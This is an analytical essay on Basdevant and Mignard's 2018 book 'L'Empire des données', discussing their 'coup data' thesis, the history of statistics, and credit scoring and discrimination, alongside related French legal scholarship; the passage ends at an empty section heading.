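# "L'Empire des données" (2018) by Adrien Basdevant and Jean-Pierre Mignard

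## The book, its authors and its reception in France

*L'Empire des données. Essai sur la société, les algorithmes et la loi* ("The Empire of Data: An Essay on Society, Algorithms and the Law") is a French essay by two Paris lawyers, Adrien Basdevant and Jean-Pierre Mignard. Don Quichotte, part of Éditions du Seuil, published it in March 2018. Two years later it still had no English translation.

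Basdevant and Mignard argue that whoever holds data holds power, and that algorithms which citizens cannot inspect are taking over work that belongs to law. They call this the "coup data", a pun on "coup d'État". In *Data Empire*, an interview about the book, however, Basdevant (2020) rejects opposing innovation "out of fear or laziness". He says the real danger is a future where people live under algorithms they can neither understand nor challenge.

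The publisher markets Basdevant and Mignard's *L'Empire des données* to the general public. The blurb opens with examples of fields where algorithms now sort people, including loans, jobs, school dropout, terrorism and disease. It offers readers a history of data collection and ways to protect themselves. Basdevant also has professionals in mind. "A coder needs to become an ethicist and the judge a statistician," he told his interviewer, and he wanted philosophers, biologists and entrepreneurs in the discussion too.

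### Algorithms and big data

Six months after the book, Basdevant and Mignard (2018) published the article *Big Data et intelligence artificielle* in the banking-law journal *Banque & Droit*. They define an algorithm as a finite sequence of precise operations that computes a result or solves a problem, and they stress how old the idea is. A recipe is an algorithm, and so is Euclid's method for finding the largest number that divides two others, which anyone can check step by step. For 48 and 18, dividing 48 by 18 leaves a remainder of 12, dividing 18 by 12 leaves 6, and dividing 12 by 6 leaves nothing, so the answer is 6.

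Machine learning, the technique behind most current artificial intelligence, makes that kind of checking much harder. The machine generates its instructions from data instead of following ones a developer wrote, and Basdevant and Mignard point out that the developer cannot always foresee how the program will evolve or what results it will give. This is the main reason they worry about "black boxes", systems whose inputs and outputs people can see but whose workings they cannot. They also worry because companies can keep even ordinary algorithms secret.

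Big data means very large data sets, which organisations often collect continuously and search for patterns. Much of this data comes from people who barely notice they are supplying it. La Vie des idées (2018), a French online review of books and ideas, describes how web browsing and connected objects release personal details, which companies then store, process, pass on and combine with other records.

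Writers on the subject often use slogans to convey the scale of data growth, but their figures disagree. According to the book's blurb, more data were collected "this year" than in all of earlier human history. In their article, Basdevant and Mignard attribute the same claim about 2011 to the United Nations. The jurist Boris Barraud, in *Le coup de data permanent*, gives a doubling time of 18 to 24 months and adds that the last two years produced more than 90% of all available data. But one year's output can match everything before it only if output doubles every year, and at Barraud's rate the last two years would account for roughly 50 to 60% of the total. Nobody disputes that the growth was very fast, but the particular figures are best taken as illustration.

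### The two authors

Basdevant is a technology lawyer. When the book came out, he was a partner at Lysias, the Paris firm that Mignard founded, and taught data governance in a data-science master's programme run by the business school ESSEC and the engineering school CentraleSupélec. According to *Adrien Basdevant*, a short profile by the Paris think tank Institut Montaigne, he represents clients in court and advises start-ups working on AI, health data and privacy. He has since founded his own firm, Entropy. According to a portrait on its site, *Adrien Basdevant, digital trailblazing* (2024), his inspirations are the philosopher Gilles Deleuze, the basketball player Kobe Bryant and the American jurist Lawrence Lessig. Of the three, Lessig has the clearest connection to the book, since he is best known for arguing that software code regulates behaviour much as law does.

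Mignard, who is from an older generation than Basdevant, joined the Paris bar in 1974 and made his name in criminal and media law. He represented the journalist Edwy Plenel in the case over the Élysée's secret phone taps, and the families of the two youths whose deaths after a police chase set off the riots in Clichy-sous-Bois. He earned his doctorate in 2004 with a thesis on cybercrime under the jurist Mireille Delmas-Marty. By 2018 he was also lecturing at Sciences Po and sitting on the Comité consultatif national d'éthique, which advises the French state on ethics.

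Mignard is an old friend of François Hollande, the Socialist president from 2012 to 2017, and godfather to two of his children. In December 2016, the day after Hollande ruled out a second term, Mignard endorsed Emmanuel Macron, and he later spoke for Macron's campaign. Macron was president when the book appeared in 2018.

### Spring 2018

The book came out while people in France were arguing about algorithms. The Commission nationale de l'informatique et des libertés (CNIL), France's data protection authority, had run a public debate on the subject in 2017 and concluded it that December with a report titled *Comment permettre à l'homme de garder la main ?* ("How can humans keep the upper hand?"). Basdevant and Mignard adopt the CNIL's distinction between programs that a developer writes and programs that a machine derives from data.

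The French public at the time was wary of algorithms but not well informed about them. Barraud cites a January 2017 survey by the polling firm IFOP in which 80% of French respondents thought algorithms were present in everyday life and 64% saw them as a threat because of the personal data they accumulate. The CNIL (2025), in its online record of a round table on algorithms, gives more figures, very probably from the same poll, since the wording matches. In these, 53% thought algorithms were mostly a source of errors, while 47% found them mostly reliable, and 57% thought they made people's choices limited, imposed or repetitive. These questions had no middle option, and the record links the split on reliability to patchy knowledge of the technology. The poll is decent evidence that people were uneasy, but weaker evidence that they had settled views about what algorithms do.

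In March, Cédric Villani, a mathematician and member of parliament, delivered a report on artificial intelligence to the government, and on 5 April he presented it to the parliamentary office that assesses science and technology. *Réponse de Cédric Villani, premier vice-président de l'OPECST, à 26 questions d'internautes* (Villani, 2018) contains his written answers to the online questions he did not get to during the session. Basdevant and Mignard thought the report had catalysed the public's hopes and fears.

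The Cambridge Analytica affair broke the same month. The company had worked for Donald Trump's 2016 presidential campaign. According to Lebrun's *Data, IA et moi*, a French guide for the general public, it used a paid quiz to take the data of millions of Facebook users, then used that data to show people closely targeted articles. For many readers, this was the first concrete case of a private firm using data to steer citizens without their knowledge, a practice *L'Empire des données* describes in general terms.

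The fourth event was the entry into application, on 25 May 2018, of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR, or RGPD in French), the European Union's law on how organisations may collect and use personal data. The EU had adopted it in April 2016, so the Cambridge Analytica affair did not cause the regulation, but it considerably improved its reputation. *Zuckerberg, jadis opposé aux règlements européens, les copie désormais*, published in April 2018 by the online review Le Grand Continent, described an almost historic victory for European rule-making, because Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had once opposed European regulations but had started to praise the GDPR.

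*L'Empire des données* went on sale in March 2018, so it can hardly have taken account of the Villani report or Cambridge Analytica. Basdevant and Mignard could have used both in their September article, but they cite Villani, the CNIL and the GDPR and leave out Cambridge Analytica. Their examples are credit, insurance, tax fraud and university admissions, perhaps partly because they were writing for banking lawyers. The choice also fits the interview, where Basdevant lists the information people see on social networks as only one of the things algorithms now steer, along with loan rates, hiring, insurance premiums and the risk of reoffending.

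### Reception

No independent review of the book has been found in *Le Monde*, *Libération*, *Les Echos*, *La Croix*, *Le Figaro* or *Le Grand Continent*, or on the radio station France Culture.

Louis Armengaud Wurmser interviewed Basdevant, whose firm reposted extracts in English in March 2020 without giving the original outlet or date. An interview with an author is no substitute for a review, but Wurmser did challenge him. He asked how software that decides who gets credit fundamentally differs from a human who reaches the same decision, given that humans are known to be biased. Basdevant granted that the human brain may be "the ultimate black box" but answered that people can at least recognise the motives behind a human decision and see that those motives are open to challenge. That answer is open to doubt, since a bank clerk's prejudice can be as hard to prove as a hidden line of code,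 and people often misreport their own motives.

French legal scholars were working on the same problem, and at least one made nearly the same pun. Barraud, then at the University of Aix-Marseille, wrote of a "coup de data permanent", a play on *Le Coup d'État permanent*, François Mitterrand's 1964 attack on de Gaulle's use of power. He wrote his article before May 2018, since he refers to the GDPR as still to come, and he does not cite Basdevant and Mignard.

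Barraud goes further than Basdevant and Mignard, who see algorithms as a threat to law from outside. He adopts the view that a norm counts as law if it is effective in practice, and concludes that the algorithms of Google or Facebook are themselves a source of law, one that competes with the state and replaces it. But he also argues, contrary to the gloomier passages in all three writers, that this "law of algorithms" is more fragile than it looks, because no court enforces it and it lasts only as long as users go along with it.

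The book also had an American forerunner, *The Black Box Society* (2015), about the secret algorithms that rate people's credit and rank their search results. Frank Pasquale wrote it while he was a law professor at the University of Maryland. A French edition followed the same year, and Basdevant and Mignard draw on it heavily in their article. La Vie des idées reviewed Pasquale's book in June 2018, three months after *L'Empire des données* came out, and recommended it to European readers for the differences it reveals between America and Europe and the questions they share.

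Besides the book, three shorter texts present the argument in the authors' own words, though they do not carry equal weight. Basdevant and Mignard both signed the *Banque & Droit* article, which refers to the book for the term "coup data". Basdevant alone gave the interview, which is about the book. *The Digital "Coup Data"*, his solo article from December 2020, describes the coup as a seizure of power by those who process data and puts much more emphasis on European sovereignty, so it is a better guide to his later thinking than to what the two men wrote in 2018.

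### What Basdevant built on the book

Basdevant used the pun as the name of an online outlet, Coup Data, which published interviews with people such as Axelle Lemaire, a former secretary of state for digital affairs, and Sébastien Soriano, then head of the telecoms regulator ARCEP. A magazine of the same name followed in 2021, covering cybercrime, blockchain, quantum technology and AI. Entropy's *Publications*, the firm's own list, gives the outlet four goals, which are to promote a European vision of the digital world through "a new generation of pioneers", to propose public policy, to answer entrepreneurs' practical questions and to defend individual freedoms. The first goal goes back to the interview about the book, in which Basdevant used the same phrase about pioneers and complained that France could not make do with Station F, the big start-up campus in Paris. The third is newer and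 closer to the everyday work of a law firm with start-up clients.

Basdevant also joined the Conseil national du numérique, which advises the French government on digital policy, and prepared a dossier on online misinformation there with Rahaf Harfoush. For the Fondation Jean-Jaurès, a think tank, he wrote about the principles of algorithmic justice with Aurélie Jean, who holds a doctorate in science, and Victor Storchan, an AI engineer. In 2022 he, Camille François and Rémi Ronfard produced a 120-page report on the metaverse, or shared virtual worlds, at the request of the ministers for the economy, culture and digital transformation.

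Basdevant's later work on AI concerns openness. In February 2024, the software organisation Mozilla and Columbia University's Institute of Global Politics brought together more than 40 researchers and practitioners, including Basdevant, to work out what "open" should mean for foundation models, the large general-purpose models that developers adapt to many tasks. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models*, the resulting paper, is the publication singled out in the ai-PULSE conference profile *Adrien Basdevant*. According to the profile, he also advises AI companies on strategy and regulation and brings digital-rights cases.

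No public statement by Basdevant from 2025 or 2026 on how legislators should regulate AI has come to light. Entropy's *Hacking the law!* (2025), which announces a magazine portrait of him that April, is about his career and inspirations. In an undated interview on generative AI, which appears on Entropy's press page, *Media*, he says that no technology is good or bad in itself and that what matters is how people use it. The book's 2018 blurb makes almost the same claim, that data are only a tool. This view is slightly at odds with the article he wrote with Mignard that year, in which the two lawyers urge citizens to question the design of algorithms as well as their use.

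## From counting populations to the "coup data"

*L'Empire des données* opens with the history on which Basdevant and Mignard build their case. States learned to govern by counting people, companies then acquired far more powerful ways of counting, and some of the rules people live under now come from calculations they cannot see. When an interviewer asked why this history mattered, Basdevant answered that people had counted livestock, then populations, then the wealth of nations, and that "we count and classify to better govern".

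### Counting for the state

Rulers wanted to know how many soldiers they could raise and how much tax they could collect. In his 2020 article, Basdevant ties the birth of statistics to that of the modern state, which Thomas Hobbes called an "artificial man". From the 17th century, practitioners of "political arithmetic" used figures to make government less arbitrary. Basdevant also finds the link in the Latin *statisticus*, which he takes to mean what concerns the state, and *status*, which he takes to mean "inventory", though it means a condition or standing. "Statistics" does come from the word for state, by way of German scholars whose *Statistik* was at first largely a description in words of the customs, institutions and laws of the German territories.

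Historians broadly support the connection. In a presentation for the 70th anniversary of INSEE, France's statistics office, the economist Jacky Fayolle says that public statistics helped the nation-state mature as a "common cognitive space", a phrase borrowed from Alain Desrosières, the best-known French historian of the subject. In such a space, everyone describes the country through the same categories. Basdevant's account mostly leaves out what citizens gain from this. For example, an opposition party can use a published unemployment rate as easily as a minister can.

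His history also focuses on the state, as most histories of statistics did until recently. According to *L'histoire politique de la statistique, les mirages du panoptique* (Labbé, 2023), the spread of data far beyond the state since the 2000s has widened the field of study. Companies sorted people by risk long before computers, since insurers were already using mortality tables to price life insurance in the 18th century. They now sort more people, more finely and for more purposes.

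### Samples, averages and whole populations

In *Big Data et intelligence artificielle*, Basdevant and Mignard call the average a "fiction" that helped people understand a population. Statisticians extrapolated from a sample and knowingly passed over rare behaviour in favour of common behaviour. Basdevant and Mignard argue that big data analysis takes in everything, so nobody needs to set aside cases far from the average. Basdevant adds in the interview that it picks up, in real time, "weak signals" that would otherwise have gone unnoticed.

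This contrast is too neat, because official statisticians did not rely only on samples and averages. *L'Empire des données* itself begins its history with censuses, which count everyone. Statisticians took up sampling only around the end of the 19th century, largely because full counts were slow and expensive. Basdevant's 2020 list of their tools also includes dispersion, which measures how far individuals differ from the average, and correlation, which measures how closely two things vary together.

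Machine learning still relies on averages too. A program that scores borrowers estimates the probability that someone will repay from how often people with similar characteristics repaid in the past. More data allow a finer comparison, but the score still describes a group. Unusual people have few close matches, so the estimate is often least reliable for the outliers whom big data supposedly brings back into view.

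Big data does not cover everyone either. Basdevant and Mignard write that it takes everything into account, but their later warning in the same article is sounder: the data going into an algorithm are often incomplete, wrong or out of date. One of their prominent examples is the Human Brain Project, a European research programme which, they report, gathered images of millions of patients from about a hundred hospitals. That collection contains only people who reached a hospital and had a scan. Similarly, many commercial data sets omit people without a smartphone, a bank account or a regular internet connection.

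Collecting more records does not fix this kind of gap. Suppose a data set covers 90% of a population, and 5% of the people in it have trouble paying their bills, compared with 30% of those outside it. The rate for the whole population is 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 30%, or 7.5%, but the data set would give 5% whether it held nine thousand people or nine million. A random sample of just 1,000 people from the whole population would usually come within about 1.6 points of the true rate. In 1936 the American magazine *Literary Digest* collected more than two million postal ballots, but its sample had the same kind of gap. It predicted that Alf Landon would beat Franklin Roosevelt, who won 46 of the 48 states.

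The French critics Coutellec and Weil-Dubuc raised a related objection before the book came out, in *Big data ou l'illusion d'une synthèse par agrégation* (2017), which is mainly about health data. They start from Henri Poincaré's remark that a pile of facts is no more a science than a pile of stones is a house, and they criticise the belief that adding data together produces understanding. Basdevant shares their suspicion in 2020, when he describes the faith that measuring every signal gives direct access to reality without interpretation. He is a better critic of big data on this point than he and Mignard were in 2018, when they presented full coverage more or less as a fact.

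### Correlation in place of causes

Basdevant and Mignard say the next step is a change in reasoning, because analysts who used to deduce conclusions from a hypothesis and a model now induce general rules from whatever patterns the data contain. "Data thus replace facts," they write, and algorithms become "the new oracles".

Basdevant and Mignard see a conflict here with the way courts work. They invoke Spinoza's distinction between an adequate cause, through which an effect can be fully understood, and an inadequate one, which explains it only in part. A correlation need not be a cause of either sort. A judge has to look closely at an individual to judge an act, and cannot rely only on the fact that similar people tend to do similar things.

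Whether a correlation is enough depends on what someone does with it. L'Empire des données gives a fairly defensible example in the British tax authority's Connect software, which compares tax returns with signs of how people really live, including photographs they post. The book reports that Connect flags prompted 83% of British tax investigations in 2014. An inspector who follows up a flag still has to establish what the taxpayer earned, and the taxpayer can answer. An investigation is unpleasant for an honest person, but the correlation only determines where the inspector looks. If the tax authority fined people because of a flag alone, it would be punishing them for resembling tax evaders.

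Causes also matter to anyone who wants to change something. Officials in New York used data to find illegally subdivided flats at high risk of fire. They could send inspectors to the right buildings without knowing why people lived in such conditions, but reducing bad housing would require knowing the reasons. Correlations can also stop holding without warning when their causes are unknown. Google Flu Trends estimated the spread of flu from people's Google searches, and in early 2013 its estimates were about double the level of flu-like illness that American health authorities recorded.

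Barraud also points out that many correlations are pure chance. An analyst who tests 20,000 irrelevant variables at the usual 5% threshold should expect about 1,000 of them to look significant. Competent developers test a model on data that was not used to build it, which removes many of these chance correlations but not those that are real but unjust. For example, a neighbourhood may correlate with unpaid debts because lenders avoided it for decades. Barraud wants someone to check for such correlations before they become rules, which requires more than a test of accuracy.

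### From description to pre-emption

Early statisticians described a population as it was. Basdevant argues that self-learning algorithms have moved on to predicting what people will do and then to prescribing what should happen to them, so that "data make the law". Barraud describes the same shift in terms of legal philosophy. Since David Hume, philosophers have distinguished what is from what ought to be, and modern law depends on the distinction, because a parliament can forbid what most people do. A program removes that distinction when it turns regularities in behaviour into the standard for treating people.

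Basdevant calls the end point pre-emption, which means arranging the environment so that a risky act never happens. For example, a lender rejects bad payers in advance, stewards turn back a supposedly dangerous person before he gets near the stadium, and someone who has crossed paths with a person showing signs of Covid-19 is told to stay away from work and the local food shop. Basdevant objects that this logic removes uncertainty by removing differences between people, and that politics consists in deciding under uncertainty.

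Basdevant's most striking example comes from criminal law. He asks what remains of the presumption of innocence for people with "a 93% chance of re-offending". French law generally punishes an attempted crime once the person has begun to carry it out. He fears that predictive systems would move that threshold back, first to preparing the crime and then to merely fitting the profile of someone who could commit it. He compares this to the theories of Cesare Lombroso, the 19th-century Italian criminologist who thought he could recognise born criminals by their physical features.

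Basdevant gives no source for the 93%, but it works as a thought experiment. Even if the figure were accurate, 7 in every 100 people with that score would not reoffend, and nobody could tell from the score which 7. The example is less clear on the law, because the presumption of innocence protects a person accused of something that has already happened. A judge deciding on early release has to consider the future, with or without software, and a decent estimate may be fairer than a hunch. French legislators had also already relied on predictions of reoffending without big data. A law of February 2008 allows the state to keep certain serious offenders in detention after they have served their sentences, if they have a grave personality disorder and a very high probability of reoffending.

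The stadium case is more troubling than early release, since the person turned away may have done nothing wrong. Turning him away also makes it impossible to test the prediction about him, a problem Basdevant does not spell out. A man kept out of the stadium cannot show that he would have behaved, just as a borrower refused a loan cannot show that she would have repaid it. If the operator counts each refusal as a danger avoided, the system will look accurate however many mistakes it makes.

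In the same article, Basdevant calls artificial intelligence "nothing other than an advanced form of statistics". That description fits the scoring systems he has in mind better than it fits today's general-purpose models. Developers still begin by training these models to predict the next piece of text in enormous collections, which is statistical work, and then reward them for successful answers. But the models have produced working software and new mathematical proofs, and knowing that their training was statistical does little to explain how they arrived at either. Basdevant's worry about opacity therefore applies to these models better than his account of samples and averages does.

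### Rules nobody voted on

Governments were the first users of statistics, but companies now hold much of the data and write the programs. Basdevant said in 2020 that the digital giants oppose national laws with "their own constitutions", meaning their terms and conditions, which users must accept in full and rarely read. Platforms then apply these standards through their code, without prior debate.

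Barraud develops the idea by arguing that terms of service are unilateral regulations in the form of contracts, because a company applies the same text to everyone and nobody negotiates it. His examples include Facebook blocking accounts that post Gustave Courbet's painting *L'Origine du monde* or the photograph of a naked girl fleeing a napalm attack in Vietnam. A private company was in effect deciding what people could show in public, which democracies normally leave to legislators and courts.

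The word "constitution" overstates what such documents do, since a constitution also restrains those who govern under it, while a platform can usually rewrite its own terms. The terms also do not always prevail. When a French teacher sued Facebook for closing his account after he posted the Courbet painting, the company relied on a clause sending disputes to California. The Paris court of appeal struck down the clause in 2016. States can still overrule platforms, but in this case it took one user several years of litigation over a single painting.

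The concern was still present in 2025, when CIRIEC France published *Numérique, action publique et démocratie*, a collective volume on digital technology and public action. In the opening chapter, Henri Verdier, a former head of the French government's digital directorate, and his co-author observe that the dominance of certain firms and states' dependence on their technology have created a fear of losing the political power to define a common destiny.

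### What "coup data" means

In the interview, Basdevant defines the coup data as "the overthrow of the rule of law in favor of algorithmic governance". He means that those who own data hold power and that opaque algorithms increasingly dictate the laws of daily life. He adds that it "does not necessarily mean the end of the rule of law", though it could if people lost the ability to understand and challenge those algorithms.

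The qualification fits poorly with the definition, because the overthrow is incomplete if the rule of law still stands. The joint article of September 2018 defines the coup data more mildly, as giving data a dominant place without being able to control how others collect, analyse and use them. By 2020 Basdevant was hoping that citizens would "appropriate" the coup data instead of suffering it, which is hard to reconcile with calling it a coup. The term makes most sense as a warning about where things are heading.

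Although Basdevant links power to owning data, he rejects the idea that each person should own theirs. He jokes that if he owned the data point "Adrien", nobody else could use the name without paying him for a licence. He argues that individuals could not put a price on their genetic code or their taste in music, and would end up selling them for almost nothing. He adds that a single piece of data has little value until someone combines it with others. So the power he describes belongs to whoever can gather and connect data, which need not be a private company or involve personal information. One of his examples is the RATP, the public operator of the Paris metro and buses, which for a long time refused to give the travel app Citymapper its timetables and live delays.

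"Coup" suggests a sudden and illegal seizure of power from the state, but many of the systems that worry Basdevant and Mignard are the state's own, including the tax software and APB, the platform that used to assign French school-leavers to university courses. Soufron (2018), in *Éthique et Big Data*, notes that France's 1978 data protection law already prohibited fully automated decisions with legal consequences, and that the authorities censured APB on that basis in 2017. He concludes that the law does not have so much trouble keeping up with innovation. Basdevant and Mignard could fairly reply that approving a system is different from approving its criteria, since a parliament may authorise software to allocate places without ever discussing how it handles ties between candidates.

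With private platforms, the objection is that people chose to join. Barraud accepts that this is not tyranny, since users agree very willingly, but he doubts that they know what they are agreeing to. He also thinks that anyone who wants to use a smartphone or the web fully has to accept being tracked. He notes that recommendations follow users' habits as well as shaping them. This looks more like dependence than conquest. Barraud's phrase "coup de data permanent" suits it rather better, since Mitterrand's original title described a way of exercising power that went on year after year.

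### Barraud, Rouvroy and Supiot

It is not clear who thought of the pun first. Barraud treats the CNIL's public debate as finished and was writing before the GDPR took effect, so his article dates from between late 2017 and May 2018. He probably wrote it before the book appeared, but the dates do not prove it. Basdevant and Mignard do not cite him in their September article, and French lawyers could easily have thought of the same pun independently.

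The idea behind the pun predates it. In 2013 the legal philosopher Antoinette Rouvroy and the philosopher Thomas Berns described "algorithmic governmentality". In the passage that Barraud quotes, power acts on people through the many profiles assigned to them, often automatically, from the digital traces of their daily lives, rather than through their bodies or consciences. Basdevant's remarks about profiles and pre-emption closely resemble this account. The theme had also reached the general press before the book came out, in a *Le Monde* interview titled *En 2018, résistez aux algorithmes avec la philosophe Antoinette Rouvroy* ("In 2018, resist algorithms") (Rouvroy, 2017).

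Alain Supiot, a labour lawyer at the Collège de France, supplied the contrast between law and calculation in *La Gouvernance par les nombres* (2015). According to a 2016 review in La Vie des idées, Supiot thinks calculation belongs in contracts, where people exchange quantities. In his view, the state stands above those contracts as a third party that guarantees people's identities, and law provides the sense of proportion that calculation lacks. He blames the totalitarian regimes of the 20th century, with their belief that science could supply norms, for devaluing the ideal of a society under freely adopted laws. In 2020, Basdevant wrote of a transition from "the reign of law to governance by calculation", which is almost a paraphrase of Supiot. *La critique de la gouvernance par les nombres* (2025), an article in *Archives de philosophie du droit*, still applies Supiot's ideas to the digital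 world.

Supiot, Rouvroy and Berns are more pessimistic than Basdevant and Mignard, whose remedy is algorithms that citizens can understand and contest. If Supiot is right, a perfectly transparent system could still do harm, because the mistake is using a number to settle a question of justice. If Rouvroy and Berns are right, people may not notice that there is anything to contest, since a profile can shape what they are offered without anyone giving them an order. Basdevant and Mignard borrow the diagnosis but keep a lawyer's confidence in challenge and review. That confidence seems reasonable when someone is refused a loan or university place, because they know that a decision has gone against them, but much less so when they were never shown a job advertisement.

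### Data as a tool

The blurb for Basdevant and Mignard's book describes data as only a tool. Three months after the book came out, Soufron called that kind of view one of the two great misunderstandings of the digital age. He argues that technologies are not neutral, least of all those that come so close to the workings of the human mind.

Soufron's case is partly historical. The pioneers of computing set out to extend human abilities, and the American military paid for much of what followed, including research behind the internet, graphical interfaces and voice recognition. This history is interesting but proves little about the present, because people can use a technology in ways its funders never intended. Soufron partly concedes this when he praises Wikipedia and the early blogs. His better argument is that whoever chooses the data and designs the algorithm builds in a preference, which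 users cannot remove by behaving well.

Barraud gives the example of Twitter's trending topics. As he describes it, the algorithm measured how fast the use of a term was accelerating rather than how many people were using it. This favored celebrity news, which flares up suddenly, over political subjects that spread slowly over weeks. Twitter did not have to censor anyone to produce this result, and users could not change it by taking more interest in politics if that interest still grew slowly.

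If Soufron is right, society must ask how people use an algorithm and sometimes also decide whether to have it at all. He proposes authorising or banning particular algorithms, much as the 1978 law restricted the collection of data on political opinions and ethnic origin. Basdevant and Mignard's call to question the design of algorithms comes close to his position, and their argument depends more on it than on the blurb's line about tools. If data were only a tool, voters would have little reason to object to hidden code so long as the people running it meant well.

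## Scoring, discrimination and hidden criteria

Credit scoring, which estimates how likely someone is to repay, is the example Basdevant and Mignard develop most fully in *Big Data et intelligence artificielle*. A lender collects records about an applicant, chooses which characteristics count, and scores her by comparing her with earlier customers who shared them. The lender then uses the score to help decide whether to give her a card, and with what limit. Problems can arise at every step, and cleaning up the data, the first remedy the two lawyers suggest, addresses only some of them.

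### Wrong data

Incomplete or false records may cause discrimination that nobody intended. To show how unreliable scoring can be, Basdevant and Mignard cite Pasquale's *The Black Box Society*. Experian, TransUnion and Equifax, the three big American credit bureaus, each score millions of people. According to Pasquale, a study of 500,000 files found that 29% of consumers had scores that differed by at least 50 points between bureaus. He adds that 50 points can cost a borrower tens of thousands of dollars over the life of a loan, and concludes that the scoring looks arbitrary unless the bureaus have different, secret aims.

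The figure is better evidence of inconsistency than of error. Two scores that far apart can hardly both be the best estimate of the same risk, but we cannot tell from the gap which bureau is wrong, or why. One bureau may hold a false record, another may be missing a loan, or their formulas may differ, in which case correcting the data would not help. American consumers can already see the information a bureau holds on them and correct mistakes, according to *Big Data* (2016), a report by the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer-protection agency. A borrower can use that right to remove a debt she never had, but not to find out how much the debt affected her score.

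### Choosing what counts

Basdevant and Mignard describe three firms that assessed borrowers on much more than their repayment record. Wonga, a British start-up, considered what time of day people applied, as a clue to whether they had a job. Kreditech, in Germany, used 20,000 data sources, including people's location, browsing and Facebook friends. ZestFinance considered how fast applicants scrolled through the terms of use and whether they typed only in capitals or only in lower case.

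Basdevant and Mignard give no source for these descriptions, and they do not say how much weight any of these signals carried or whether anyone was refused a loan because of one. Wonga is also a poor example of their point that lenders judge people by the company they keep, because the hour at which someone applies is her own behaviour. Kreditech's interest in Facebook friends is a better example.

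Wonga illustrates a different problem, the use of one fact as a stand-in for another. Lenders commonly ask about employment, which few people would call absurd, and an applicant can answer with a payslip. But if the software treats applying at eleven in the morning as a sign of unemployment, a nurse on night shifts who applies then has no chance to correct it, because she does not know that the hour matters.

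Unusual data can also help people. Some of the specialists who gave the FTC their views thought the concerns were overstated or not new, and argued that big data could create opportunities for people on low incomes. This argument is fairly persuasive in the case of people who have never borrowed, since a lender who relies only on repayment history has no information about them.

Basdevant and Mignard also warn that the choice of data and the way developers write the program can reproduce social or personal prejudices. This can happen even when the records are accurate. In *L’emprise des algorithmes*, her review of Pasquale's book for La Vie des idées, Desmoulin-Canselier gives the example of software that rates districts for crime using the results of police checks. If officers check people more often in one district, they will find more offences there, and the software will rate it as more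 dangerous even if its residents break the law no more than anyone else. The FTC gives a similar example from hiring, in which a company whose program considers only graduates of top colleges reproduces any bias in those colleges' admissions.

### Other people's debts

Lenders traditionally compare a borrower with people who had the same credit record, such as a few late payments. The FTC describes newer products that may use a postcode, social media activity or shopping history instead.

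Basdevant and Mignard write that one credit card company was shown to have lowered some customers' limits because other customers of the same shops had repaid badly. They attribute this to the FTC's "annual report" for 2016, but it is a special report on big data, based on a workshop, an earlier seminar and recent research. "Shown" is probably too strong, since *Big News on Big Data*, a summary by the law firm Faegre Drinker, treats the practice as an example of how poor or incomplete data can harm people and doesn't name a company.

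Suppose, as an invented example, that 1,000 of a lender's customers shop at a certain store and 8% of them default, compared with 2% of customers who shop elsewhere. The lender responds by cutting the credit limit of everyone who shops there from €2,000 to €1,000. Of the 1,000 people penalised, 80 would have defaulted. The other 920 would have repaid, but they lose half their credit because of how other shoppers at the store behave. The lender avoids at most €80,000 in losses and withdraws €920,000 of credit from people who would have repaid it.

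The lender is not being irrational, since the store's customers are four times as likely to default. But if 8% of people with one late payment, a traditional criterion, went on to default, a lender who penalised them all would also be wrong about 92 in 100 of them, so the number of mistakes doesn't set the shop rule apart. A late payment, however, is something the borrower did with a debt, and she can try not to repeat it. Where she buys her groceries has no such connection with how she treats her debts, and she would have no reason to shop elsewhere unless the lender told her.

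### CompuCredit and the marriage counsellor

Basdevant and Mignard complain that people never learn the criteria that decide their access to credit, insurance, jobs and some social benefits. They quote Pasquale, who asks whether a card company may raise a couple's interest rate because they see a marriage counsellor, and whether cardholders should know about it. They cite *FTC v. CompuCredit* (2008) as a real case.

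CompuCredit sold credit cards to Americans with poor credit. The FTC (2008) alleged that it advertised one card with a limit of "up to $3,250" without properly disclosing that half the credit would be unavailable for the first 90 days. During that time, the company would also monitor purchases and might cut the limit based on an undisclosed "behavioral" scoring model. Consumerist's news item *Use Your Credit Card At A Marriage Counselor* lists tyre shops, massage parlours, bars, billiard halls and marriage counsellors' offices among the places where, according to the FTC, using the card could count against a customer.

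The case is real but narrower than Pasquale's question. It concerned credit limits rather than interest rates, and the FTC objected that CompuCredit had hidden the scoring, not that it had used marriage counselling as a criterion. The company's general counsel defended the practice in *BusinessWeek*, as reported by the marriage magazine Hitched (2008), saying that each use of a card was a new decision to lend and that such models were common in the industry.

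CompuCredit settled in December 2008, so no court decided whether the allegations were true. Violation Tracker, a database of corporate penalties, records about $114 million in credits to customers for fees resulting from deceptive marketing, plus a $2.4 million civil penalty. It lists Atlanticus Holdings as the company's current parent. If CompuCredit had clearly disclosed its scoring rule, the FTC would have had little basis for its complaint on this point, but couples could still have lost credit for seeking help.

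Pasquale argues more broadly that black boxes result as much from legal secrecy as from technical complexity. Desmoulin-Canselier cites his example of Google, which invoked freedom of speech to avoid justifying a search ranking but presented itself as a passive intermediary when people sued it for defamation. Pasquale wants lenders to keep tamper-proof records of their decisions that inspectors can open. Desmoulin-Canselier finds some of his proposals vague, including one to license decision-making algorithms much as American authorities license medicines.

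### Acceptable and unacceptable criteria

Basdevant and Mignard do not object to sorting itself. An algorithm that rates borrowers has to distinguish between them, and in that sense it discriminates by nature. They argue that it should do so on "objective and socially acceptable" criteria and not produce blacklists on far-fetched grounds. In the interview, Basdevant cites another case worth debating, plane ticket prices that vary with the buyer's laptop.

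A criterion can be objective and still be unacceptable. Marriage counselling might be an example, since divorce is expensive and counselling could therefore predict unpaid debts. American law already excludes some criteria of this kind. According to the FTC, a lender may not refuse single people or offer them worse terms than married people, even if the data show that single people repay less often. Companies sometimes exclude such criteria voluntarily. One employer found that staff who lived near work stayed longer in their jobs, but another left distance out of its hiring program because neighbourhoods differ in their racial make-up.

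Better data can make the problem worse. Basdevant and Mignard cite the economist Jean Tirole on group insurance, where selecting good risks already disadvantages the unemployed and older people in poor health. If insurers could predict illness perfectly, the sick could not afford cover. Basdevant and Mignard are right that accuracy is not enough, but "socially acceptable" leaves open who decides what is acceptable, and people disagree sharply about that when the criterion is poverty.

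### The French benefits agency's risk score

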